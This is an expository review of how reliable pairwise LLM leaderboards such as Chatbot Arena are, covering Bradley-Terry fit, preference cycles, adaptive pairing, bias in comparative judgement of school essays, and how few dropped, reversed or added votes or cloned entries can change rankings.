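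Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These results imply the order A, B, C, but the ratings still depend on how often each pair meets. A leads C by 141 points if A and C never meet, and by about 94 if all pairs are equally common. If A and B never meet, A leads C by only 70 points and ties with B.

With more players, even the order can be wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so their true order is clear. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time, and each of them beats player 5 99% of the time. Player 3 plays only player 5, so its rating reflects that 99% win rate. Player 2 never plays player 5 and is linked to it through player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, and player 4 beats player 5 only 51% of the time. Even with unlimited games, player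 3 is rated more than 600 points above player 2.

Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and calculated bootstrap intervals as Chatbot Arena did. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order.

### Average win rate and the make-up of the field

Under even pairing, the ranking has a simple meaning. Suppose a platform draws the two models for a battle independently, so that each model j turns up as an opponent with the same frequency q(j) for everyone. Tang and colleagues show that the condition for model i then becomes

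```
sum over j of q(j) × true win rate(i, j)
    = sum over j of q(j) × predicted win rate(i, j)
```

A model's imaginary battle with itself counts as half a win on both sides of the equation. The left side is model i's average win rate against the field. The right side rises with model i's strength and is the same function for every model. A model with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher rating, whether or not preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

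Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Average win rate gives the true order if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but may not if they satisfy only the weak form. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%, so B ranks first although A beats both other models.

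A model's average win rate also depends on which other models have entered. If a fourth model that voters treat exactly like B joins the cycle, with equal pairing, A has two opponents that it beats and C has two that it loses to. A rises to about 35 points above C, though C still beats it 60% of the time. A developer could add such models on purpose. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which deals with manipulation, tries a variant of the Borda count that weights each model by one over its rank.

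In practice, some pairs of models have met far more often than others at Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analyses data from September 2024, when only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models had met. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a battle, so strong models tended to meet strong opponents. The weights that Arena introduced in July 2025 move its ratings closer to what they would be if all pairs were equally common, but only among pairs that have met.

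### Voters who want different things

Cycles may seem to require confused voters, but consistent ones can produce them too. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people with different rankings are enough. Suppose an arena has equal numbers of programmers, writers and translators, and each group on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly:

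| Group and its order | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers: A, B, C | 89% | 89% | 1.5% |
| Writers: B, C, A | 1.5% | 89% | 89% |
| Translators: C, A, B | 89% | 1.5% | 89% |
| All votes together | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The bottom row is the cycle from the earlier example. More votes don't help in such cases. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) reports a simulation in which pooling hides systematic disagreement among judges. A single Bradley-Terry fit recovered the correct ranking in none of 50 runs, while a model that allowed for the judges' differences recovered it in 48.

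Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's voters differ so much that a single ranking means little. The researchers analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate rankings by language, language family and type of task. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last in votes in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of the votes. In more than 96% of votes, at least one of a set of five subgroup rankings predicted the winner within a set margin of error, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

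These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the subgroup rankings rest on as few as 50 votes, and Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking with up to 51 adjustable gaps can match 50 votes very well by fitting noise. Chance alone could also produce a high figure for the set of five. A confident ranking in random order agrees with any given vote half the time, so for about 97% of votes, at least one of five such rankings would agree.

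Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. But the same figure would result if every pair split 64 to 36, which could happen even if all voters had identical tastes and chose with some randomness. They also take a 50-point gap on Arena's leaderboard to mean a 53% chance of winning, whereas on the chess scale it means 57%.

Even so, some of the variation is probably real. Language groups produced more widely spread ratings than random groups of votes did, although small groups exaggerate the spread. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that models from the same family tend to do better or worse than expected on the same topics. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) found, in a simulation based on Arena data, that some of the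 top groups in a Bradley-Terry ranking failed a test of stability, which concerns how well a short list of models serves voters with different tastes.

### Evidence of misfit in Arena's votes

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found a cycle in Arena's votes on images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model, and every data set they examined had such a winner. So a cycle among lower-ranked models need not put first place in doubt.

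However, observed win rates between close models can form a cycle by chance, so counting cycles overstates how many are real. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of the sets from Chatbot Arena, and Elo in 68%. Some of Bradley-Terry's remaining 23% may reflect noisy results on pairs with few votes. Conversely, Toyoda points out that a test may find no violation of transitivity because there are too few data to reveal one.

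Tang and colleagues tested the whole Bradley-Terry model on eight data sets, from chess and tennis to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles. They added extra terms to the model and checked whether these improved its predictions, which they should not if the model is true. The test rejected the model on all eight. On the Arena data, it found no departure from the model with the standard extra terms, but it did with terms designed to pick up cyclic patterns (p = 0.001). Another version of the test, which allows for pairing based on past results, rejected the model much more strongly. With so many votes, though, even a tiny departure can be statistically significant.

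Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes, comparing models' results against related models with their results against all others. They found that the better of two related models wins more reliably than the ratings imply. Two versions of the same model give similar answers in most respects, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Votes between versions of one model were as lopsided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict for a rating gap 37% larger. The excess was 26% for different sizes of one generation and 12% for other models from the same company.

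For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a gap of about 105 rating points. Their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%, or a gap of about 73 points. A platform that mostly paired the two with each other would therefore publish a wider gap than one that mostly paired them with other models.

### Why the ratings often predict well anyway

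Tang and colleagues rejected the model but found that simple ratings still predicted results well. On most of their data sets, Elo did better than a system that gave each player several numbers and could represent cycles. It also did better than one that kept a separate win rate for every pair. More flexible systems have more values to estimate, and when each player has few games, the estimation errors outweigh the gain in realism.

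Arena has enough votes per model to test the flexible systems fairly, but they predicted results no better than Elo. Tang and colleagues measured average log loss, which penalizes giving the actual result a low probability. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607, the system with several numbers per model 0.6611, and separate win rates 0.6619. Bakshi and colleagues similarly found that models designed for cycles improved predictions on new votes by at most about 0.02%.

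*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) estimates that 70% of sets of three players in the strategy game StarCraft II violate stochastic transitivity. A model that allows for such violations predicted 76.6% of results correctly, against 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. In professional tennis, the same model did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry.

The size of the misfit limits how far a pairing rule can move the ratings. If each model in the three-model cycle beats the next 51% of the time instead of 60%, removing a pair creates a false gap of 14 points instead of 141. For unrelated models, which account for about 89% of Arena's votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that results against common opponents predicted head-to-head results almost perfectly on average. When they corrected the ratings for family resemblance, models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved more than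 8 points or three places. On a smaller set of votes from 2025, a correction based on answer similarity moved some models by up to 21 points.

Ratings that predict well on average can still be badly wrong about a particular pair, because pairs that meet often count for more in the average. In the 60% cycle, suppose A and C meet a tenth as often as the other pairs. A's rating is then 105 points higher than C's, although C usually beats A. The average log loss is still only about 1% higher than it would be if every predicted win rate were exactly right.

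## Simulations of adaptive pairing with known strengths

Nobody knows the true strengths of the models in a live arena, so nobody can measure the error in its ratings. In a simulation, researchers set the strengths, generate votes with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and compare the estimates with the strengths they set. They have found that a good pairing rule reaches a given precision with fewer votes than random pairing. They have also found that a rule that mostly pairs models of similar strength can push the estimates too far apart when comparisons are few, and make them look more reliable than they are.

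### The rule in the Chatbot Arena paper

Written out in full, the adaptive rule proposed in *Chatbot Arena* is:

```
P(pair a comes next) is proportional to
    √( variance(a) / n(a) ) − √( variance(a) / (n(a) + 1) )
```

Here n(a) is the number of votes on the pair so far, and variance(a) is an estimate of how variable its results are. The first square root is the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and the second is the uncertainty after one more vote. Pairs whose uncertainty would fall the most come up most often, but every pair has some chance of being chosen.

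The gain from an extra vote shrinks quickly as a pair collects votes. If two pairs are equally variable, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen next as one with 400. The rule therefore mostly evens out the number of votes per pair, and close matches get only slightly more. In a simple version that uses the variance of a single win-or-lose vote, a pair that splits 50–50 ends up with about 23% more votes than a pair that splits 90–10.

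To test the rule, the Chatbot Arena team fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 real votes, treated the fitted strengths as the truth, and simulated new votes from them. They measured precision by the width of the confidence intervals. For win rates, reaching a width of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the adaptive rule, or 35% fewer. For scores, reaching a width of 0.3, or about 52 rating points, took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the adaptive rule, or 5% fewer.

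The smaller saving for scores is expected, because the rule is designed to reduce uncertainty about each pair's own win rate. A model's score draws on every vote that links it to the others, so a few pairs with few votes affect it less. An arena that publishes scores would save only about 5% of its votes with this rule.

The paper combines the rule with inverse-probability weighting, which gives a vote less weight the more likely its pair was to appear. For win rates, the weighted estimate is right on average after any number of votes, which avoids the bias that a plain win percentage has on short records. For scores, the target is the ratings that equal pairing would produce, which is also the target Sargent and colleagues use.

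### Looking for close matches

Other rules deliberately pair models of similar strength, because a vote on an even match carries the most information:

| Rating gap | Stronger model wins | Information, compared with an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 116 points | 66% | 90% |
| 150 points | 70% | 83% |
| 261 points | 82% | 60% |
| 434 points | 92% | 28% |
| 1,000 points | 99.7% | 1% |

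In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe an arena that collects votes inside ordinary apps and pairs only models whose ratings differ by less than a set limit. They simulated 100 models with ratings between 400 and 1,400 and tried different limits, with 10,000 to 100,000 battles. The estimates were most accurate at a limit of about 150 points. A wider limit puts more votes into lopsided matches, while a narrower one links the best and worst models only through long chains of opponents, with uncertainty growing at every link. In a related calculation for 10,000 battles, pairing by closeness reduced the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing.

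That simulation is favourable to the method in two respects. First, it paired models by their true ratings, which a live platform can only estimate, so a lucky start could not affect a model's later opponents. Second, the models' ratings were very widely spread. A random pair carries on average about 53% of the information of an even match when ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 points, but about 95% when they are spread over 200, so choosing close matches saves very little in the narrower field.

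A game between two equal players is hard to predict, but it adds almost no information if their strengths are already well known. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen (2005) therefore start from a probability distribution for each player's strength and choose the set of pairings with the largest expected gain in information. On simulated data, they compared this method with random pairing and with a system used in chess tournaments.

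The best rule also depends on how noisy the votes are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on simulated data in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Picking the pair with the most uncertain result recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to separate the estimates relative to their uncertainty did better.

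### Adaptive comparative judgement in schools

Schools and examination boards have used adaptive pairing to assess essays and design portfolios since the 2000s. In comparative judgement, a teacher reads two pieces of work and picks the better one instead of marking each. Software then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. In the adaptive version, it also uses earlier choices to decide which pieces to compare next.

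*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the original ACJ procedure, developed at Goldsmiths, University of London. The first round paired the work at random. The next three used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs entrants with the same number of wins. From then on, the software re-estimated the strengths after each round and looked for pairs about 116 rating points apart, where the better piece should win two times out of three. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 portfolios, covering little more than 5% of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

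Other studies reported similar results. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and reported a reliability of 0.97. Such figures are meant to give the share of the spread in the estimates that reflects real differences in quality:

```
reliability = ( variance of the estimates − average squared standard error )
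              / variance of the estimates
```

If chance pushes the estimates apart and the standard errors do not grow to match, the formula counts the extra spread as real. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that this can happen. Their simulations of adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above 0.8 from random data, which contained no real differences.

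Alastair Pollitt, one of the method's developers, objected that such simulations did not resemble real assessments. Bramley and Vitello then ran an experiment with 150 English essays from the GCSE, the examination that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners compared the essays under adaptive pairing and another under random pairing. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in a nearly complete round-robin. Hamilton and Tawn later reanalysed the data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024).

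| | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates, in natural-log units | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| The same in rating points | 808 | 307 | 264 |

Adaptive pairing spread the ratings of the same essays more than two and a half times as far as random pairing did. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random. By the formula, these figures imply a typical standard error of about 0.8 log units in the adaptive study and 0.9 in the random one. Almost all of the apparent improvement in reliability therefore came from the wider spread.

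Bramley and Vitello used the round-robin to measure the stretching and lowered the adaptive figure to 0.84. This is still above 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have helped. But the random study's estimates agreed slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' work, and the two studies used different judges.

A more direct check is to have two panels judge the same work separately. If both panels have a reliability of 0.95 and share standards, their results should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the software calculated a reliability of 0.95 but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Some of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about what makes a good essay. In two mathematics assessments that used the same software, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 and the reported reliability was around 0.9, so the inflation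 varies between assessments.

### How early luck stretches the scale

Suppose 100 essays are equally good. In the first round, the software pairs them at random and the judges in effect pick winners at random, which leaves 50 winners and 50 losers. From then on, the software compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers.

Results within each group are about even because the essays are equally good, but these results don't show how the winners compare with the losers. Only the first round compared the two groups, and the winners won it 50 to 0 by definition. Zermelo's estimator therefore puts an unlimited distance between two groups of equally good essays, however many comparisons the judges make within each group.

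Comparisons between the groups would correct the error, but these are the ones that the software avoids. If it does allow some, and each group wins half of them, the false gap shrinks:

| Later comparisons between the groups | Winners' total record against losers | False gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50–0 | Unlimited |
| 50 | 75–25 | 191 points |
| 450 | 275–225 | 35 points |
| 4,950 | 2,525–2,475 | 3 points |

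Real adaptive software divides the essays less rigidly, but the same thing happens gradually. An essay's estimate depends on its own record and on its opponents' estimates. Suppose an average essay is lucky and wins 14 of 20 comparisons. Against average opponents, that record would put its estimate about 147 points above its true level. Under adaptive pairing, its opponents will mostly be essays that have also done well, partly by luck. If their estimates are 80 points too high, the same record puts its estimate about 227 points too high. Under random pairing, the opponents' good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

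This is consistent with the earlier result, which Hamilton and Tawn also derive, that the pairing rule drops out of the likelihood. They point out that adaptive pairing makes sets of results with extreme estimates more common. Unlike the short-record bias, this bias can arise even when every essay has the same number of comparisons, because it comes from the choice of opponents.

Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each, using three distributions of strength. They ran 1,000 simulated assessments for each combination of distribution and pairing method, and compared four corrections that keep the estimates finite and reduce bias. All four worked well with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, the estimates were still too high on average for strong items and too low for weak ones. Only the correction that adds a small fraction of an imaginary win for each item against every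 other item brought the overall spread of the estimates close to the true spread.

Adding imaginary games against an average opponent, the common fix for unbeaten players, worked less well than the correction that links every pair. On the real essays under adaptive pairing, the imaginary games reduced the spread from 4.60 log units to 2.59, while the correction reduced it to 1.91. A stronger version of the correction reduced it to 1.43, in line with the combined data, but shrank the estimates too much under random pairing. The right amount of correction therefore depends on how adaptive the pairing is.

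Another remedy is to make the pairing less adaptive. Kimbell describes simulations that Rangel-Smith and Lynch published in 2018, with 100 items and 40 rounds. When judges could tell the items apart easily, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing. But it exaggerated the reliability in the early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a minimum gap of 261 to 434 points between paired items, and not trusting the reliability figure until after 12 to 15 rounds. Bramley agreed that a gap of 261 points with 15 rounds would remove the inflation. However, this loses much of the efficiency of adaptive pairing, since a comparison at that distance provides only 60% as much information as an even match. Bramley questioned whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile.

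Wang and colleagues set a maximum distance because they wanted the most precise ratings when the platform already knows which models are close, whereas Rangel-Smith and Lynch set a minimum distance because they had to allow for software that uses the same noisy results to find close pairs and to estimate the strengths. Jayasinghe and colleagues choose some pairs at random, which allows them to prove that their estimates converge to the true strengths under adaptive pairing.

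### From school essays to arenas

The Chatbot Arena results look encouraging and the school results alarming mainly because the researchers measured different things. The Chatbot Arena team measured how many votes it takes to narrow the intervals when the model is correct, while Bramley and his colleagues checked whether the reliability reported afterwards was accurate. An adaptive rule can improve precision and still lead people to overstate it.

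The pairing rules also differ. The Chatbot Arena rule sends votes to pairs with few votes, whatever the models' ratings, so it keeps comparing strong models with weak ones. The school software avoids such comparisons once it has estimates.

Arenas also have far more data per competitor. After 14 even comparisons with opponents of known strength, the standard error of an essay's estimate is about 93 rating points. For a model with the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before listing it, the standard error is about 11 points. Early luck can still affect which opponents a new model meets in its first few dozen battles, but later votes will mostly correct its rating if the platform keeps pairing it with a broad range of models. They would correct it less well if the platform paired new models only with those that appeared equally strong.

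None of these simulations can show conclusively how well a pairing rule works in a live arena. Simulated voters always vote, and no developer withdraws a weak model. When researchers draw votes from the Bradley-Terry model, leaving out pairs of models far apart in strength only makes the ratings less precise, but with real preferences it can change the ratings that the estimator converges to. The Chatbot Arena team took a realistic set of strengths from real votes, but replacing those votes with simulated ones removed any preference cycles and differences between voters in the originals.

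## Reanalysis of published votes: how few matches decide a ranking

Several researchers have taken votes published by a platform, changed a few of them and refitted the ratings. Their main test case is a set of 57,477 votes on 64 models that the Chatbot Arena team released in 2024. Removing two of those votes puts a different model in first place. Results like this show that little separated the top models, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could move the ratings just by choosing the pairs.

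### How far one vote moves the ratings

Nobody can try every possible deletion. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Researchers instead estimate each vote's influence, meaning how far the ratings would move without it. The ordinary fit gives every vote a weight of 1, and dropping a vote lowers its weight to 0. Calculus gives the rate at which the ratings start to change as the weight falls, and the method assumes that this rate holds all the way down:

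```
change in a rating gap from dropping a vote ≈
    − (result − predicted win rate) × pull
```

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the bracket measures how surprising the vote was. The pull is how far the gap moves for each unexpected win on that pair. It depends on the comparison graph and is large when few votes constrain the two models' ratings.

In the earlier three-player example, A beat B 7 to 3, which put A 147 points ahead. The pull is 1 / (10 × 0.7 × 0.3) natural-log units, or 83 rating points. The formula predicts that dropping one of A's losses widens the gap by 0.7 × 83 = 58 points, and that dropping one of A's wins narrows it by 0.3 × 83 = 25. Refitting shows that the actual changes are 70 and 27. The estimates are rough because one vote is a tenth of the data, and a standard correction for this brings them to 64 and 28. With thousands of votes per model, the formula's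 error for a single dropped vote is tiny.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed the method for studies in economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. The program ranks all the data points by influence, drops the few most influential and refits the model exactly. The refit proves that those deletions change the conclusion, but a smaller set might also have done so. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the number needed.

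### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to leaderboards. The top two models in the Arena data were versions of GPT-4, and in the two decisive votes one of them lost to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred GPT-4's answer each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, told MIT News that the voters may have mis-clicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

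The votes need not be mistakes, though. A model that wins 90% of its matches against weak opponents still loses one in ten, and the method selects these upsets because the bracketed term in the formula is largest for them.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to reversing votes and adding new ones. They allowed changes of up to 5% of each data set. The table gives the number of changes that put a different competitor first.

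| Data set | Votes or games | Drop (Huang and colleagues) | Drop (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reverse | Add, choosing only the pair | Add, choosing pair and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 77 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found | None found |
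| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found | None found |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | None found | 9 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found | None found |

The two searches disagree most on WebDev Arena, where one needed 18 deletions and the other 179. Refitting confirmed both results, so the upper limit is 18, and the result of 179 shows how loose these limits can be.

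"None found" in the last column also does not show that these leaderboards would withstand someone who could repeat a match. Reversing a vote shifts the balance between the leader and a rival by at most one win. Adding a win for the rival over the leader shifts it by half a win when the two are level. If 12 reversals unseat the leader on WebDev Arena, then 25 added wins for the rival over the leader must do so too, and the search could add up to 525. The same argument gives at most 51 added wins for Vision Arena and 93 for MT-Bench, again within the limits. The search probably used each possible match only once, which would explain why it missed these results. MT-Bench has six models, so it has only 15 pairs.

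### Choosing only the pair

The test in which the program chooses only the pair comes closest to measuring what a pairing rule can do. A fixed rule gives each win to the model with the higher current rating. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, nine such matches changed the leader.

A runner-up can overtake the leader in this test by collecting wins over models rated just below it. The fitted ratings give it about a 50% chance of winning each of those matches, so each guaranteed win exceeds the expected result by nearly half a win. A guaranteed win over a very weak model adds almost nothing to its rating.

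Real voters would not always pick the higher-rated model. If they voted as the fitted ratings predict, the surprises would average out to zero, as in the earlier argument about adaptive pairing. If the nine added matches were between equally strong models, the higher-rated model would have only a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine. Fixing the winner in advance is a form of outcome control, although Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe the test as data collection "without outcome control".

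Nine guaranteed wins give the higher-rated model at most 4.5 more wins than expected. In 81 ordinary votes on even matches, a model would finish at least 4.5 wins above expectation by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

A better test of pairing would draw each added result from the recorded votes on that pair. Unlike the test with a fixed winner, it could detect systematic bias that a pairing rule introduces into the ratings when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

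### Near-ties at the top

Huang and colleagues assumed no manipulator. Their own checks suggest that the change of leader after two deletions is mainly evidence that two models were almost level, rather than that the leaderboard is open to manipulation.

In one check, they deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The Chatbot Arena leader kept first place in 77 of the trials. Deleting 1% of votes at random typically shifts a rating gap by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader lost first place in 23% of trials, so its original lead must have been less than a tenth of a standard error. The votes were therefore almost no evidence that the leader was better than the runner-up. On every other data set they tested, the leader kept first place in all 100 trials.

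They also removed the runner-up and all its matches. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions instead of two. When they removed the second- to fifth-ranked models, it took 63. Basketball has no careless voters, but the results are similar. Deleting 17 of 109,892 games changes which of 50 NBA teams ranks first.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is harder to overturn because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. The gaps between the models' ratings may be just as important, since MT-Bench compares only six models. When AI judges replaced the experts on MT-Bench, changing the leader still required deleting 40 of 2,400 votes, whereas on Chatbot Arena, deleting only 9 of the AI judges' 49,938 votes was enough.

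Spacing matters further down the ranking too. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, it took 29 deletions to change which models were in the top three, three deletions for the top five, and one deletion each for the top ten and the top twenty. Most of the order is still stable. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 votes chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, fell from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

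A near-tie can still be worth exploiting, because first place brings publicity even when the lead is meaningless. A routine change to Arena's filter for very common prompts could also swap two close models unintentionally, because the filter removes far more votes than the handful in these experiments.

Confidence intervals protect against some of this. Huang and colleagues repeated their search using Arena's rule that models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Changing the group in first place then took 29 deletions instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to finish above the higher one with no overlap between their intervals, which took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their order.

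For each data set, they ran this test on the neighbouring pair that looked easiest to separate. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena, these were the models ranked 22nd and 23rd. Reversing one vote was enough to swap them, and reversing 12 was enough to give the lower-ranked model a clear lead. Intervals therefore make accidental changes less misleading, but someone who can choose which recorded votes to alter can also create a clear lead.

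### What carries over to millions of votes

More votes make the ratings more precise, but the share of votes that decides a rating lead of a given size stays roughly constant. Broderick and colleagues prove this for a wide class of estimates that includes Zermelo's. As votes accumulate, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the effect of dropping the most influential 1% of votes approaches a fixed size. This holds even when the statistical model is exactly right.

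Their most striking example is a trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88, and removing one household turned it into a gain of $0.40. A single vote in a large arena cannot have as much influence as that household, because profits can be enormous, while the result of a vote can differ from the predicted result by at most one win.

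Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November, based on 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The leaderboard page does not give each model's vote count, so this rough calculation assumes one. If each of the two had 40,000 votes from fairly even matches, turning about 400 of the runner-up's losses into wins would close the gap. If each had 10,000 votes, about 100 reversals would be enough.

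| Votes for each of the two models | Reversals that close a 7-point gap | Share of the runner-up's votes | The gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 100 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 40,000 | About 400 | 1% | 2.8 |

The share is the same in both rows, but only the second gives good evidence that the leader is better. 400 reversals are 0.004% of the 9.2 million votes on the leaderboard. That figure makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because most of those votes involve neither model. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

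Near-ties also occur in categories with many votes. Arena's category for software and IT services had more than three million votes, and its leader was one point ahead on the same day. With 40,000 votes per model, reversing about 58 votes would close that gap.

These calculations and both reanalyses leave out Arena's weighting, which might make fewer votes enough if they were on rarely shown pairs. But deleting or reversing votes requires access to the records, so outsiders can only add votes, on the pairs that the site shows them.

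### Removing a whole model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also deleted every match of the model whose removal their method predicted would change the ranking most. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, this removed 6.2% of the matches and moved 28 of the other models, one of them by 10 places. Five of the top ten places went to different models. In the NBA data, removing one team deleted 0.5% of the games and moved 27 teams, one of them by 13 places. On MT-Bench, removing one model deleted 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the others.

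The ranking changed less than the Chatbot Arena figure suggests, because a model that moves 10 places shifts 10 others by one place each. The change in Kendall's τ implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the remaining models changed order.

The number of matches a model had played was the best predictor of how much removing it changed the ranking, but the correlation was only 0.41. A model with many matches links many others, so without it their relative ratings depend more on comparisons through different opponents. The experiment did not include a control that deleted the same number of votes at random, so the results do not show whether the other models moved because of noise or because the Bradley-Terry model does not fit.

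It is also a harsher change than retirement on Arena, where a retired model's past votes stay in the calculation.

### Choosing the next pair

The same influence scores can help a platform decide which match to show next. Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked three models from each data set, added 12 matches to narrow each one's confidence interval, and compared three ways of choosing the matches. The first used influence scores. The second used the rule from the Chatbot Arena paper, restricted to pairs that included the chosen model. The third drew pairs at random from the whole leaderboard.

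On average, the interval narrowed by 0.37% with influence scores, 0.32% with the Arena-style rule and 0.02% with random pairs. The difference between the first two is smaller than the variation between data sets, and on one data set the Arena-style rule did better.

Random pairs did poorly because a random pair from 64 models includes the chosen model only about 3% of the time, so most of the 12 matches did not involve it. Choosing that model's opponents at random would have been a fairer comparison.

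With only 12 matches, no rule for choosing pairs could have narrowed a model's interval much. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, and the average model in the human Chatbot Arena data had about 1,800. Twelve more would narrow its interval by about 0.33%, whichever reasonably close opponents the platform chose.

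## Experiments with extra entries and selective voting

People outside an arena can influence which votes come in, though they can't delete any. A developer can enter extra models, and visitors can choose what to ask, when to vote and which answer to favour. Researchers have measured how much each of these could change a rating. Almost all their experiments use simulated votes or copies of old ones, so they are much better evidence of what the calculation allows than of what a live platform would let through.

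### A clone as a second lottery ticket

A clone is a second entry of the same or nearly the same model. In the earlier preference-cycle example, a near-copy moved the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model did not hold. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that clones can benefit whoever submits them even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

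In this set-up, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and the platform ranks models by estimated strength, without ties. Each developer wants one of its models to come first, overall or in a group such as models below a certain price. All entries are public.

A clone helps a developer because it collects its own votes, so its rating has its own random error. Suppose ten developers each enter one model and all ten are equally good, so each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. With ten copies, it is 10 in 19, or 53%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If each entry gets 1,000 votes, the higher-rated of two identical entries is rated about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of six about 14 points too high.

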